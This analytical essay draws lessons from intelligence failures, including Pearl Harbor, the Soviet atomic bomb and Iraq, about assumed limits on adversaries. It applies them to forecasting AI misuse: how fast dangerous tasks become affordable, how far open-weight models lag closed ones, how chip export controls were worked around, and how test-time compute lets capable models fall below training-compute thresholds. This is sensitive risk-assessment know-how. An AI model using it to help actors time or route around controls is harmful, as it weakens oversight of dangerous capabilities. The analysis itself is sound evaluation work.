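In the last trial, one torpedo out of three still stuck in the mud. Only 50 of the modified torpedoes were ready when the fleet left for its assembly point. One carrier stayed behind to collect the rest and caught up two days before the fleet set out for Hawaii.

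Stark's assumption was therefore correct for both the Japanese and the Americans when he wrote it, but it stopped being correct in the autumn. Cox (2021), in the official navy account *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941*, dates the solution to late October and adds that no American knew of it.

Some warnings were available. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy ranked torpedo planes second among the dangers to Pearl Harbor, after bombers. British aircraft had attacked the French battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar in July 1940 in about 42 feet of water. Stark's letter mentions that ship and calls the water there very shallow, but only as an example of how to arrange nets. In June 1941 the Navy Department informed the naval districts, with a copy to Kimmel, in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941) that torpedoes had run well after dives of considerably less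 than 75 feet. The department warned that no depth could any longer be assumed safe, although an attack in 60 feet or more was much more likely.

That letter withdrew the general limit, but nobody withdrew the conclusion about Pearl Harbor that depended on it. The mistake was harder to see at the time, because "considerably less than 75" did not necessarily mean 45. Officers also had a worse reason for confidence. Cox reports that many believed Japan's technology was inferior and so could not do what American torpedoes could not. On 7 December, torpedoes did the most damage to the ships.

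### Artillery supply at Dien Bien Phu

In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a valley in north-western Vietnam, and set up a base supplied by air. Their commanders assumed that the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, could not bring many heavy guns over the mountains or keep them supplied with shells. They also assumed that French artillery would destroy any gun that opened fire. They made these assumptions because the roads were poor, France controlled the air, and a similar base at Na San had beaten off the Viet Minh.

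The Viet Minh improved the roads and used trucks, tens of thousands of porters, and bicycles rebuilt to carry heavy loads. Soldiers hauled howitzers up the slopes by hand and dug them into covered positions that French gunners could hardly see or hit. Bombardment soon closed the airstrip, and the garrison fell on 7 May 1954.

French radio intelligence had tracked the Viet Minh's heavy division towards the valley of Dien Bien Phu, so the commanders knew that guns were coming. They were wrong about the number of shells and about their own ability to silence the guns. They also misjudged which side supply would constrain more. The Viet Minh could spread their supplies over many routes and carriers, but the French depended on one runway within range of the hills, so supply became the binding constraint on the French.

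### Uranium for the first Soviet bomb

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reconstructs how the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates judged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The analysts responsible were physicists and engineers, many of them from the wartime American bomb project. Soviet secrecy left them little to study, so they turned to the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure.

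In June 1947 intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. The figures came from prewar geological surveys, which showed no rich deposits. American ore contained 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often had only 1 or 2%. The United States and Britain had taken control of sources elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could have no more than a small pilot reactor.

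The Soviet Union got around the limit by using poor ore, including deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence, and by mining territory it controlled abroad. According to the mining company Wismut, mining in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, began in April 1946 and supplied uranium for the first Soviet bomb. A State Department note attached to a July 1949 estimate puts Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons (about 82%) came from outside the country, so even a perfect survey of Soviet geology would have missed most of the supply.

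The analysts had a strong warning from Bitterfeld, also in the Soviet zone. A chemical engineer there reported that his plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that such a quantity could only have had a nuclear use. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures, and shipping papers later showed calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

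The calcium shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In the June 1947 report, analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but dismissed the idea because the estimated uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. They used their assumption about the reserves to reject the evidence against it. Their own figures did not require this, because the assumed supply would have lasted more than three years at 60 tons a month. That was a reason to expect a small stockpile, but not a late first bomb.

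| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The first estimate, which rested on the least evidence, came closest.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) reports that analysts' earlier figures for Soviet uranium were too low. It raises the estimated number of Soviet bombs but leaves the most probable date for the first one at mid-1953.

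The 1949 estimate contains a second assumed limit. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow neutrons. The analysts had proof of a large heavy-water programme but not even rumours of suitable graphite. They calculated that a project relying on heavy water alone could not produce a bomb before mid-1951, though they did not rule out graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the Soviet Union had chosen a graphite reactor.

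Besides uranium and reactors, espionage also affected how soon the Soviet Union could test a bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test, writes that it saved the Soviets a year or two. He also writes that the CIA's director, Admiral Hillenkoetter, defended the agency's estimate before Congress, saying it was off by a few months. That is roughly fair for the earliest date in the estimate, which fell about ten months after the actual test, but the most probable date fell nearly four years after it. An agency that gives two dates should say beforehand which one it expects people to plan around.

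### Iraq's obsolete method

Before the 1991 Gulf War, foreign governments watched Iraq for the enrichment methods that modern nuclear programmes used, above all gas centrifuges. They paid little attention to electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land in a different place. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned the method because it consumed enormous amounts of electricity and labour for a tiny output, and analysts assumed that nobody would choose it again.

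Iraq, by contrast, needed enough enriched uranium for a few weapons, at almost any price, without attracting attention. Much of the old American work on calutrons, the machines Iraq used for enrichment, was public. Iraq could make many of the parts itself or buy them without the scrutiny that centrifuge technology drew. Inspectors found the calutrons only after the Gulf War.

Analysts who took the method seriously could have seen the clues. The design was in the open literature, and Iraq had physicists who knew about large magnets and was putting up large buildings with very heavy power supplies. Each clue proved little alone. "Obsolete" had meant that the method was too expensive for the United States, but analysts took it to mean unusable.

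Calutrons were still a poor way to enrich uranium, and by 1991 Iraq's had produced far less highly enriched uranium than a bomb requires. Iraq had got around the controls on buying technology, but it had not solved the low output that had led others to abandon the method.

### Workarounds that did not exist

In the late 1950s, American estimates projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". Analysts knew that Soviet industry could build such missiles but lacked good evidence of how many it had built. The first model was huge, slow to fuel and dependent on elaborate launch sites, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for something better. After satellites had photographed much of the country, the national estimate of September 1961 put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The earlier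 estimates had assumed that the Soviet government would order as many missiles as its factories could produce.

The second overestimate arose partly because analysts had missed Iraq's large secret calutron programme in 1991 and were reluctant to miss another. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, despite sanctions and years of inspections. They read Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as preparation for centrifuges, although specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more suitable for ordinary rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

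This case had warnings too, such as the dispute over the tubes and inspectors' failure to find weapons in early 2003. But to someone who assumes the enemy is good at hiding things, empty buildings look like evidence of hiding. Analysts explained away evidence that a limit on Iraq was holding, whereas in the Bitterfeld case analysts had rejected evidence that a limit was failing.

*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) treats the American and British warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion as a success, but finds gaps in Western estimates of Russia's capability and Ukraine's ability to resist. In October 2021, officials reported that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, but Russia did not take the city. Officials could count troops and battalions on the border, but the count was little help in judging whether the army could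 supply and coordinate an advance against serious resistance.

French military intelligence made the opposite mistake when it concluded that conquering Ukraine would come at a "monstrous cost" and that Russia would therefore choose another option. It was right that Russia would suffer heavily. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the prospect of heavy losses does not stop an attacker who underestimates them or is willing to accept them. Analysts therefore need to estimate separately whether the enemy will try and whether he will succeed.

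### What famous failures leave out

These cases do not show how often assumed limits fail, because historians chose cases in which somebody was badly wrong. Suppose analysts relied on 200 assumed limits, of which 190 held and ten failed. The ten failures would lead to inquiries and books, but most of the 190 successes would lead to neither, because no attack or weapon appeared. Someone who read only the books would think that assumed limits nearly always fail, when the true rate was 5%.

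The same selection bias affects overestimates. Nobody knows how many suspected workarounds turned out to be harmless before they led to war. Including three overestimates alongside four underestimates makes the account fairer, but the seven cases are still not a representative sample. Gustafson and colleagues note that the academic literature on intelligence failure is large and growing, while examples of success remain few.

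Similarly, warnings look clearer afterwards because investigators search the files for signs of the event that happened and ignore signs of events that did not. The American system for detecting nuclear tests is a rare case in which the false alarms are on record. According to Burr, radioactive traces from the Soviet test set off its 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. An officer who dismissed every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed the Soviet test.

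How seriously to take a sign depends on how often it would appear anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assumed limit in twenty is failing, and that a certain kind of sign appears in 60% of those cases and in 5% of the rest. After seeing the sign, an analyst should put the chance that the limit is failing at

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 39%.

If the sign appears in only 0.5% of the cases where the limit holds, the answer is 86%. Trucks on a mountain road are like the first kind of sign because they could be there for many reasons. Thirty tons of pure calcium a month is like the second, rarer kind.

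### Checking the assumptions in an estimate

Intelligence agencies question their own judgements using routines they call structured analytic techniques. The best-known handbook is the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009). Of the techniques it describes, the key assumptions check is the most relevant to constraints. Analysts write down their current judgement, list everything that has to be true for it to hold, ask why each item must be true and when it might not be, and then keep only the assumptions the judgement depends on.

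Take the report of 1 June 1947 as an example.

1. **State the judgement.** The Soviet Union cannot produce a bomb before January 1950.
2. **List the assumptions.** Some of them are in the report and others are only implied.

| Assumption | Reason for believing it | Evidence against it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet uranium is limited to what prewar surveys show | The surveys looked like hard science | The calcium, and a report of ore arriving from Czechoslovakia |
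| Poor ore is of little use on a large scale | The American project had rich ore | A German physicist's account of production-scale work near Moscow |
| Export controls keep out what the project needs | The controls were broad | Calcium came from Germany's Soviet zone, beyond their reach |
| A pilot reactor is the most the Soviets can have running | Too little uranium metal | The calcium again |
| Soviet progress will at best match American progress | No other project to compare | Published American research, German specialists, and the knowledge that a bomb works |

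3. **Challenge each one.** The calcium contradicts the first and fourth assumptions directly. The fifth is a guess, and the report presents it as the worst case.
4. **Keep those that carry the judgement.** The American project took 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950. The date therefore depends on when the Soviet reactor started and how fast the work went afterwards. The total reserves matter mainly for how many bombs could follow.

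The analysts could then have written that the earliest date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950 if the first reactor was only now starting and the Soviets worked no faster than the Americans had. They could have added that if the reactor had started six months earlier, the earliest date would be July 1949. Readers would have seen that a small error in either assumption could move the date into 1949.

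The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The assumption about speed had looked like the weakest of the five, but it held almost exactly, at least for the project as a whole, while the assumption about the starting point was wrong. The check would have shown analysts which facts to look for, but not which assumption was false. It also would not have explained the more damaging figure, mid-1953, which came from later estimates.

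The important question at Pearl Harbor was whether an assumption that was true in February was still true in December. To catch such changes, an analyst can give each assumption a review date and list the decisions that depend on it, so that somebody revisits those decisions when the assumption changes.

### Starting from the surprise

In "What if" analysis, analysts suppose that a surprising event has already happened and work backward to how it could have come about. If the Soviet Union tested a bomb in the summer of 1949, it must have had a production reactor running many months earlier. The reactor needed a large load of uranium metal, and making the metal required something like pure calcium. Analysts who reasoned this way would have looked for calcium and found that they already had reports of it.

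Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, draws on the experience of Israeli intelligence, in which he served, to recommend "what if" analysis. Analysts propose hypotheses, including far-fetched ones, and work out which signals would show that each was coming true. He distinguishes a situational surprise, in which a known enemy does something thought improbable, from a fundamental surprise, which nobody had considered. "What if" analysis can help with a fundamental surprise only if somebody thinks of the scenario, so it helps to include people from outside the usual group.

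In red team analysis, some analysts take the enemy's place and make decisions with his resources. A red team in AI testing attacks an actual model, but one in military intelligence can usually only reason about what the enemy might do. Organizers choose people who know the enemy's language, institutions and history, give them his problem, and have them write their plans in the first person. For Pearl Harbor, the question would have been "We have been ordered to sink ships in 45 feet of water. What do we try?" An engineer could soon have suggested dropping torpedoes from a lower height, modifying them and practising in a shallow bay. The team could not have known that the Japanese had made this work, but it could have shown that the assumed 75-foot minimum depth was a limit of existing torpedoes rather than a physical law.

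The main danger is mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that the enemy reasons as they do. French intelligence did this in 2022 when it assumed that Russia would weigh the consequences of invading Ukraine as France did. An enemy may accept more risk, and the risk can even help him. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies a paradox formulated by Handel, a scholar of intelligence. The riskier an operation looks, the less likely the victim thinks it is, so the less he prepares and the less risky it becomes.

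Wirtz's example is the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier but thought that Hamas lacked the capability to carry it out. Days before the attack, it judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in a few places at most, but about 4,000 attackers broke through in 30 or more. Wirtz thinks that the Israelis assessed the military balance correctly. Hamas could not have beaten an alert army, but the army was not alert, and border units were at half strength because of a holiday. The constraint on Hamas depended on Israel's readiness, and Israel's confidence in that constraint helped to make it less ready.

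Handel's paradox can also apply to technology. If experts are sure that a torpedo attack in shallow water is impossible, defenders have less reason to pay for torpedo nets, and an attacker who solves the problem gains more. Even so, most wild plans fail, and these failures are easy to overlook because of the selection problem.

### Signs that a limit is weakening

An indicator list turns these exercises into signs that analysts can monitor. For one assumed limit, they list what they would expect to see if the enemy were getting around it and, separately, what they would expect if the enemy were not. They decide who will look for each sign, how often, and how many signs or which combination should lead them to reopen the estimate. They should remove any sign that they would expect in both cases, because it can't help distinguish between the two.

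Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist in warning intelligence quoted by Gustafson and colleagues, described warning as the continual examination of any developments that could indicate hostile preparation. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the most useful signs concerned logistics. Units that had taken part in an exercise stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition, support troops arrived, and medical supplies, including blood, moved towards the border. Because blood does not keep for long, moving it suggested that Russia expected to need it soon, whereas tanks can sit near a border for months as a threat.

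Even with such evidence, the predicted dates of 20 January and 16 February were wrong, and the invasion began on 24 February. Gustafson and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people stop listening if analysts warn too readily, but the warning may come too late to use if analysts wait for certainty. Grabo added that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it.

For the torpedoes, a list of indicators might have included drops in shallow bays, nets to measure how deep the torpedoes went, new fins and rushed production. All of these happened, but Americans probably could not have seen any of them. The American naval attaché in Tokyo had to report to the Japanese navy before leaving the city, and its officials watched him closely. Failing to see an indicator is falsely reassuring when nobody could have observed it, so analysts should mark such indicators as unobservable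 and not count their absence as evidence.

### Whether the techniques improve judgement

There is only weak evidence that these procedures make judgements more accurate. Most of the experiments tested a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

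*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among participants without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the technique with others from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. In a study of fifty analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found mixed evidence on confirmation bias and signs that the technique could increase inconsistency and error. Trained analysts also skipped some of its steps.

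These results do not transfer directly to the key assumptions check, which asks for a list instead of a scored table. The experimental tasks were also short problems with a known statistical answer, whereas judging a foreign weapons programme can take months. But the results do shift the burden of proof, because they show that a technique can look careful and still make estimates slightly worse. Only a comparison with analysts who did not use the technique can detect this.

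RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a small pilot study of intelligence publications, found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. That helps if the danger is an outcome nobody has thought of, but it doesn't ensure that analysts give the outcome the right probability. Analysts may also have used the techniques on subjects that already called for a wider view.

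*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) argues that many biases have an opposite, so a technique that counters one may produce the other. Analysts who learn from 1949 or 1991 to doubt every limit may start to see workarounds everywhere, as they did with Iraq in 2002. The key assumptions check should therefore also list the assumptions behind a claimed workaround: that the enemy has the parts, that they work together, that he can supply them and that he wants to. For the aluminium tubes, this would have given the rocket explanation as much consideration as the centrifuge one.

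The results for assigned dissent are also mixed. Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the plan, made better decisions than groups that relied on a single expert recommendation. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thought than a person playing the role. Israel adopted the practice after it failed to foresee the 1973 war, and Bar thinks the resulting competition between agencies improved their assessments. Israel's failure to foresee the 2023 attack does not prove him wrong, because nobody has counted how often dissenters helped.

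The clearest improvement in Mandel and colleagues' experiment came from adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the estimates of several analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. An agency could use the same method to estimate the probability that the first Soviet bomb would come before 1950, provided that the analysts wrote down their numbers before hearing one another's. Averaging removes errors that differ from one analyst to the next, but it would have done little to correct errors from the uranium surveys, which everyone in the office believed.

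## Forecasting when a resource limit will stop holding

Forecasting the limits on AI misuse is easier in one respect than it was for American analysts in the 1940s to guess how fast a secret Soviet programme was moving. Developers publish their prices, and outsiders can test most new models soon after release. An evaluator can therefore estimate when a current limit will fail, then check that estimate every few months.

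A cost limit weakens as chips improve, developers find more efficient algorithms and competing companies cut their margins. An access limit usually ends all at once, when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model or a company opens a restricted service to more customers. Past prices help to forecast how a cost limit will change, but the end of an access limit depends on what a few organisations decide to do.

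### When a task becomes affordable

Suppose that a task costs C now, that an actor has a budget B, and that the cost falls by a factor of d each year. After t years the task costs C/dᵗ. The actor can afford it once that equals B, so

t = ln(C/B) / ln(d).

If the task costs $100,000 and the actor has $1,000, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. That takes 2.9 years if the cost falls by a factor of 5 each year, 2.0 years if the factor is 10 and 1.2 years if it is 50.

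C should be the average cost of a success, not of an attempt. If each attempt costs $2,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, C is $100,000. If better elicitation raised the success rate to 20%, C would fall to $10,000, and at d = 10 the wait would shrink from two years to one. If the actor's budget grows by a factor of g each year, the denominator becomes ln(d) + ln(g). A budget that doubles every year shortens the two-year wait to about a year and a half.

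The formula works only when money is the limiting constraint. If today's models fail at every budget, a forecaster first has to estimate when a capable one will appear. METR sees some reason to think that new models typically reach certain scores that were almost impossible before at any price. Once a capable model exists, cost may not delay the actor for long. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as models improved. At that rate, a job that takes $10,000 of skilled labour would cost about $300.

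An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse. If d is 10, spending fifty times an actor's budget on a test today shows what that actor could buy in ln(50)/ln(10) = 1.7 years. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models do better with more spending on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Evaluators who test only at today's usual budgets will discover a capability at about the time many people can afford it.

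### Why estimates of price decline disagree

Published values of d run from below 2 to 900, mostly because the estimates measure different things. An early estimate from Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score. According to Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Epoch found yearly declines between 9-fold and 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

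Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the token price by the number of tokens each model used, which gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. That cost fell 5 to 10 times a year at a fixed score. They give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch's:

- Newer reasoning models use more tokens, which cancels part of the fall in price per token.
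- Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the possibly unusual first years of the market.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The rate also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A hundredfold fall would take 1.3 years at the faster rate and 8.7 at the slower. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear in the strongest models first, so their cost may fall at the faster rate for a while.

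Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, which leaves little room for profit, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After adjusting the open-weight trend for hardware improvements, they attribute about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. That growth was uneven, but its average is fairly close to the doubling every two years or so that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports for earlier chips. Together, algorithms and hardware give a d of about 4.5. Much of the remaining decline probably comes from shrinking profit margins. Margins can't shrink forever, so a forecast several years ahead should probably use a lower d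 than the recent price trend.

One unusual model can distort a fitted trend. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, and found that it fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average of the same trends was 32,000-fold, mainly because o1, the first reasoning model, was extremely expensive to run. Without the performance level that o1 distorted, the weighted average was 27-fold. When the first model to reach a performance level costs far more to run than it needs to, the next few models produce a steep decline that won't continue.

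In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. This newer estimate is based on the lowest cost of completing tasks at each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest figure. It estimates how posted prices vary with capability across the models on sale, and how that relationship changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%), which is a d of 1.7. Following each model's own price gives a decline of just 7%, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

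Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that buyers looking for the lowest price would avoid. But the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 still fell only 37% a year, and the lowest price among those above the 75th percentile fell 57%. Tracking only the cheapest model therefore doesn't fully explain why Epoch's estimate differs from Zhu's.

An August version of Zhu's paper also gave a result for completed tasks, but the November revision withdraws it. All twelve intervals for this part of the analysis include zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. These data can neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

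When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated annual price decline shrank from 40% to 29%. Leaked questions could make capability look cheaper than it is by inflating the scores of newer models.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly factor d | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early estimate | Price per token at a fixed score | 50 (9 to 900) | 1.2 years (2.1 to 0.7) |
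| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a collection of benchmarks | 73, or 27 when weighted | 1.1 or 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to complete a task | 13 | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running one benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 2.9 to 2.0 years |
| Zhu | Posted price per token across the market | 1.7 | 9 years |

An attacker needs only one adequate model, so the estimates that track the cheapest option are more relevant to misuse than a market average. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that recent training methods mostly teach models to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to keep paying for those outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given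 capability falls fast and that Ord's argument rests on limited data. Even if Ord is right about the frontier, an actor who can wait for prices to fall avoids much of that cost.

None of these estimates comes from measuring an attack. An evaluator can do better by repeating the dangerous task every few months with the cheapest models that can do it. If the cost per success falls from $100,000 to $40,000 in six months, the yearly rate of decline, d, is (100/40)², or 6.25. At that rate, an actor with $1,000 would have to wait about two more years.

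### How far open-weight models lag behind

Someone whose account an AI company has closed benefits from low prices only if an open-weight model can do the same task. Researchers measure the lag between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By May 2026, its estimate for the period since January was four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

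The lag of a single model is quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6's score interval runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi. Taken at face value, this interval is consistent with a lag of zero to about eight months.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the task. They trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model by then had reached 60. The 3.4-month figure is the time open-weight models took to catch up with an earlier score, so it doesn't show how long they will take to reach 60.

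Developers can also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so the lag on unfamiliar tasks may be longer. An evaluator worried about hacking should compare open and closed models on private hacking tasks, with equal token budgets and equally good scaffolds.

Capable models take longer to reach home computers than rented servers, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. If a closed model reached a dangerous capability in January, we could roughly forecast that an open-weight equivalent would run on rented servers between May and August, and on a good home computer by the following January.

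These dates assume that companies keep publishing their best weights, which they could stop doing for commercial or legal reasons. A single unusually good release could also end the access limit months early.

### Chip supply under export controls

Governments sometimes limit a resource on purpose. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, in order to hold back advanced computing there. Many people expected Chinese developers to train smaller models, train them later and serve fewer users. That expectation was based on the assumptions that the chips would not arrive, that substitutes would be much worse, and that nobody could build a strong model with far less computation.

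The first US export rules covered chips that combined high computing speed with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The United States extended the rules to cover these chips a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and published it in December 2024. The model's technical report gives about 2.8 million chip-hours for training, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, and kept the chips calculating while data moved over the slow links between them. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, so a developer starting from nothing could not have produced V3 for that sum.

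Chinese developers used all five kinds of workaround, and each had its own limits.

| Workaround | Example | What still limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more | Buying chips before rules took effect, and smuggling | Stocks run out, and smugglers risk prosecution |
| Substituting | Weaker Nvidia chips, and Huawei's own | Lower performance or limited production |
| Taking another route | Training methods that need less computation | Rivals with more chips can copy the methods |
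| Borrowing | Renting restricted chips in other countries | The host or a government can end the arrangement |
| Waiting | More domestic production, or looser rules | Controls on equipment and memory, and changes in policy |

The scale of smuggling is especially hard to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, published a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst who relied on official sales could therefore have badly misjudged the supply. The rules also changed in 2025, when the United States restricted and then again allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

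There is still good evidence that chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected Huawei to improve its AI computing substantially by 2030, but it also expected export controls to constrain Huawei's most important ways of scaling up.

Epoch's estimates of training compute are harder to interpret. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. Compute rose by less than half in eight months, while the index score rose from 142 to 148. A shortage of chips would explain why the training runs stayed so small, but developers may also choose this size because it makes a model cheap to run. OpenAI, which had far better access to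 chips, used a similar 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b.

A constant supply can become a tighter limit if everyone else's grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips (how much data they can move per second) has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, if a country's own total stayed the same, its share would fall by about three-quarters in a year.

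Whether the limit held depends on which claim is being tested. The controls did not keep Chinese developers from building models a few months behind the frontier, so it was wrong to assume that they could not reach a given capability without the newest chips. Chips still matter after DeepSeek, because a developer with ten times as many can use the same methods on a larger scale. No one knows how much smaller the lag would be without the controls.

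### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Regulators have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A United States executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such thresholds are convenient because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

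A threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses at test time. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The paper also describes a hypothetical hacking agent that scores below a danger threshold when tested at a standard budget, but in use makes hundreds of calls to the model, runs code and looks up newly disclosed security flaws.

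Ruiloba Portilla estimated that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to get the same score. The token counts for GPQA Diamond in the same analysis, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply a factor of about 14. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model usually does less arithmetic per token.

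Training a smaller model and using more compute per task is most attractive to people who need few results. Suppose a task takes the larger model 10¹⁷ FLOP and the smaller one 25 times as much. Training the smaller model takes 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, which saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to cover the extra compute for nearly 4 million tasks. A company with millions of daily users would soon use up that saving, but a group that wants a few thousand attempts would keep almost all of it, although someone would first have to train the model.

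However, test-time compute can't replace training indefinitely. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores in every period levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. A threshold is therefore still some guide to what a model can do, but models under the same threshold can do more each year.

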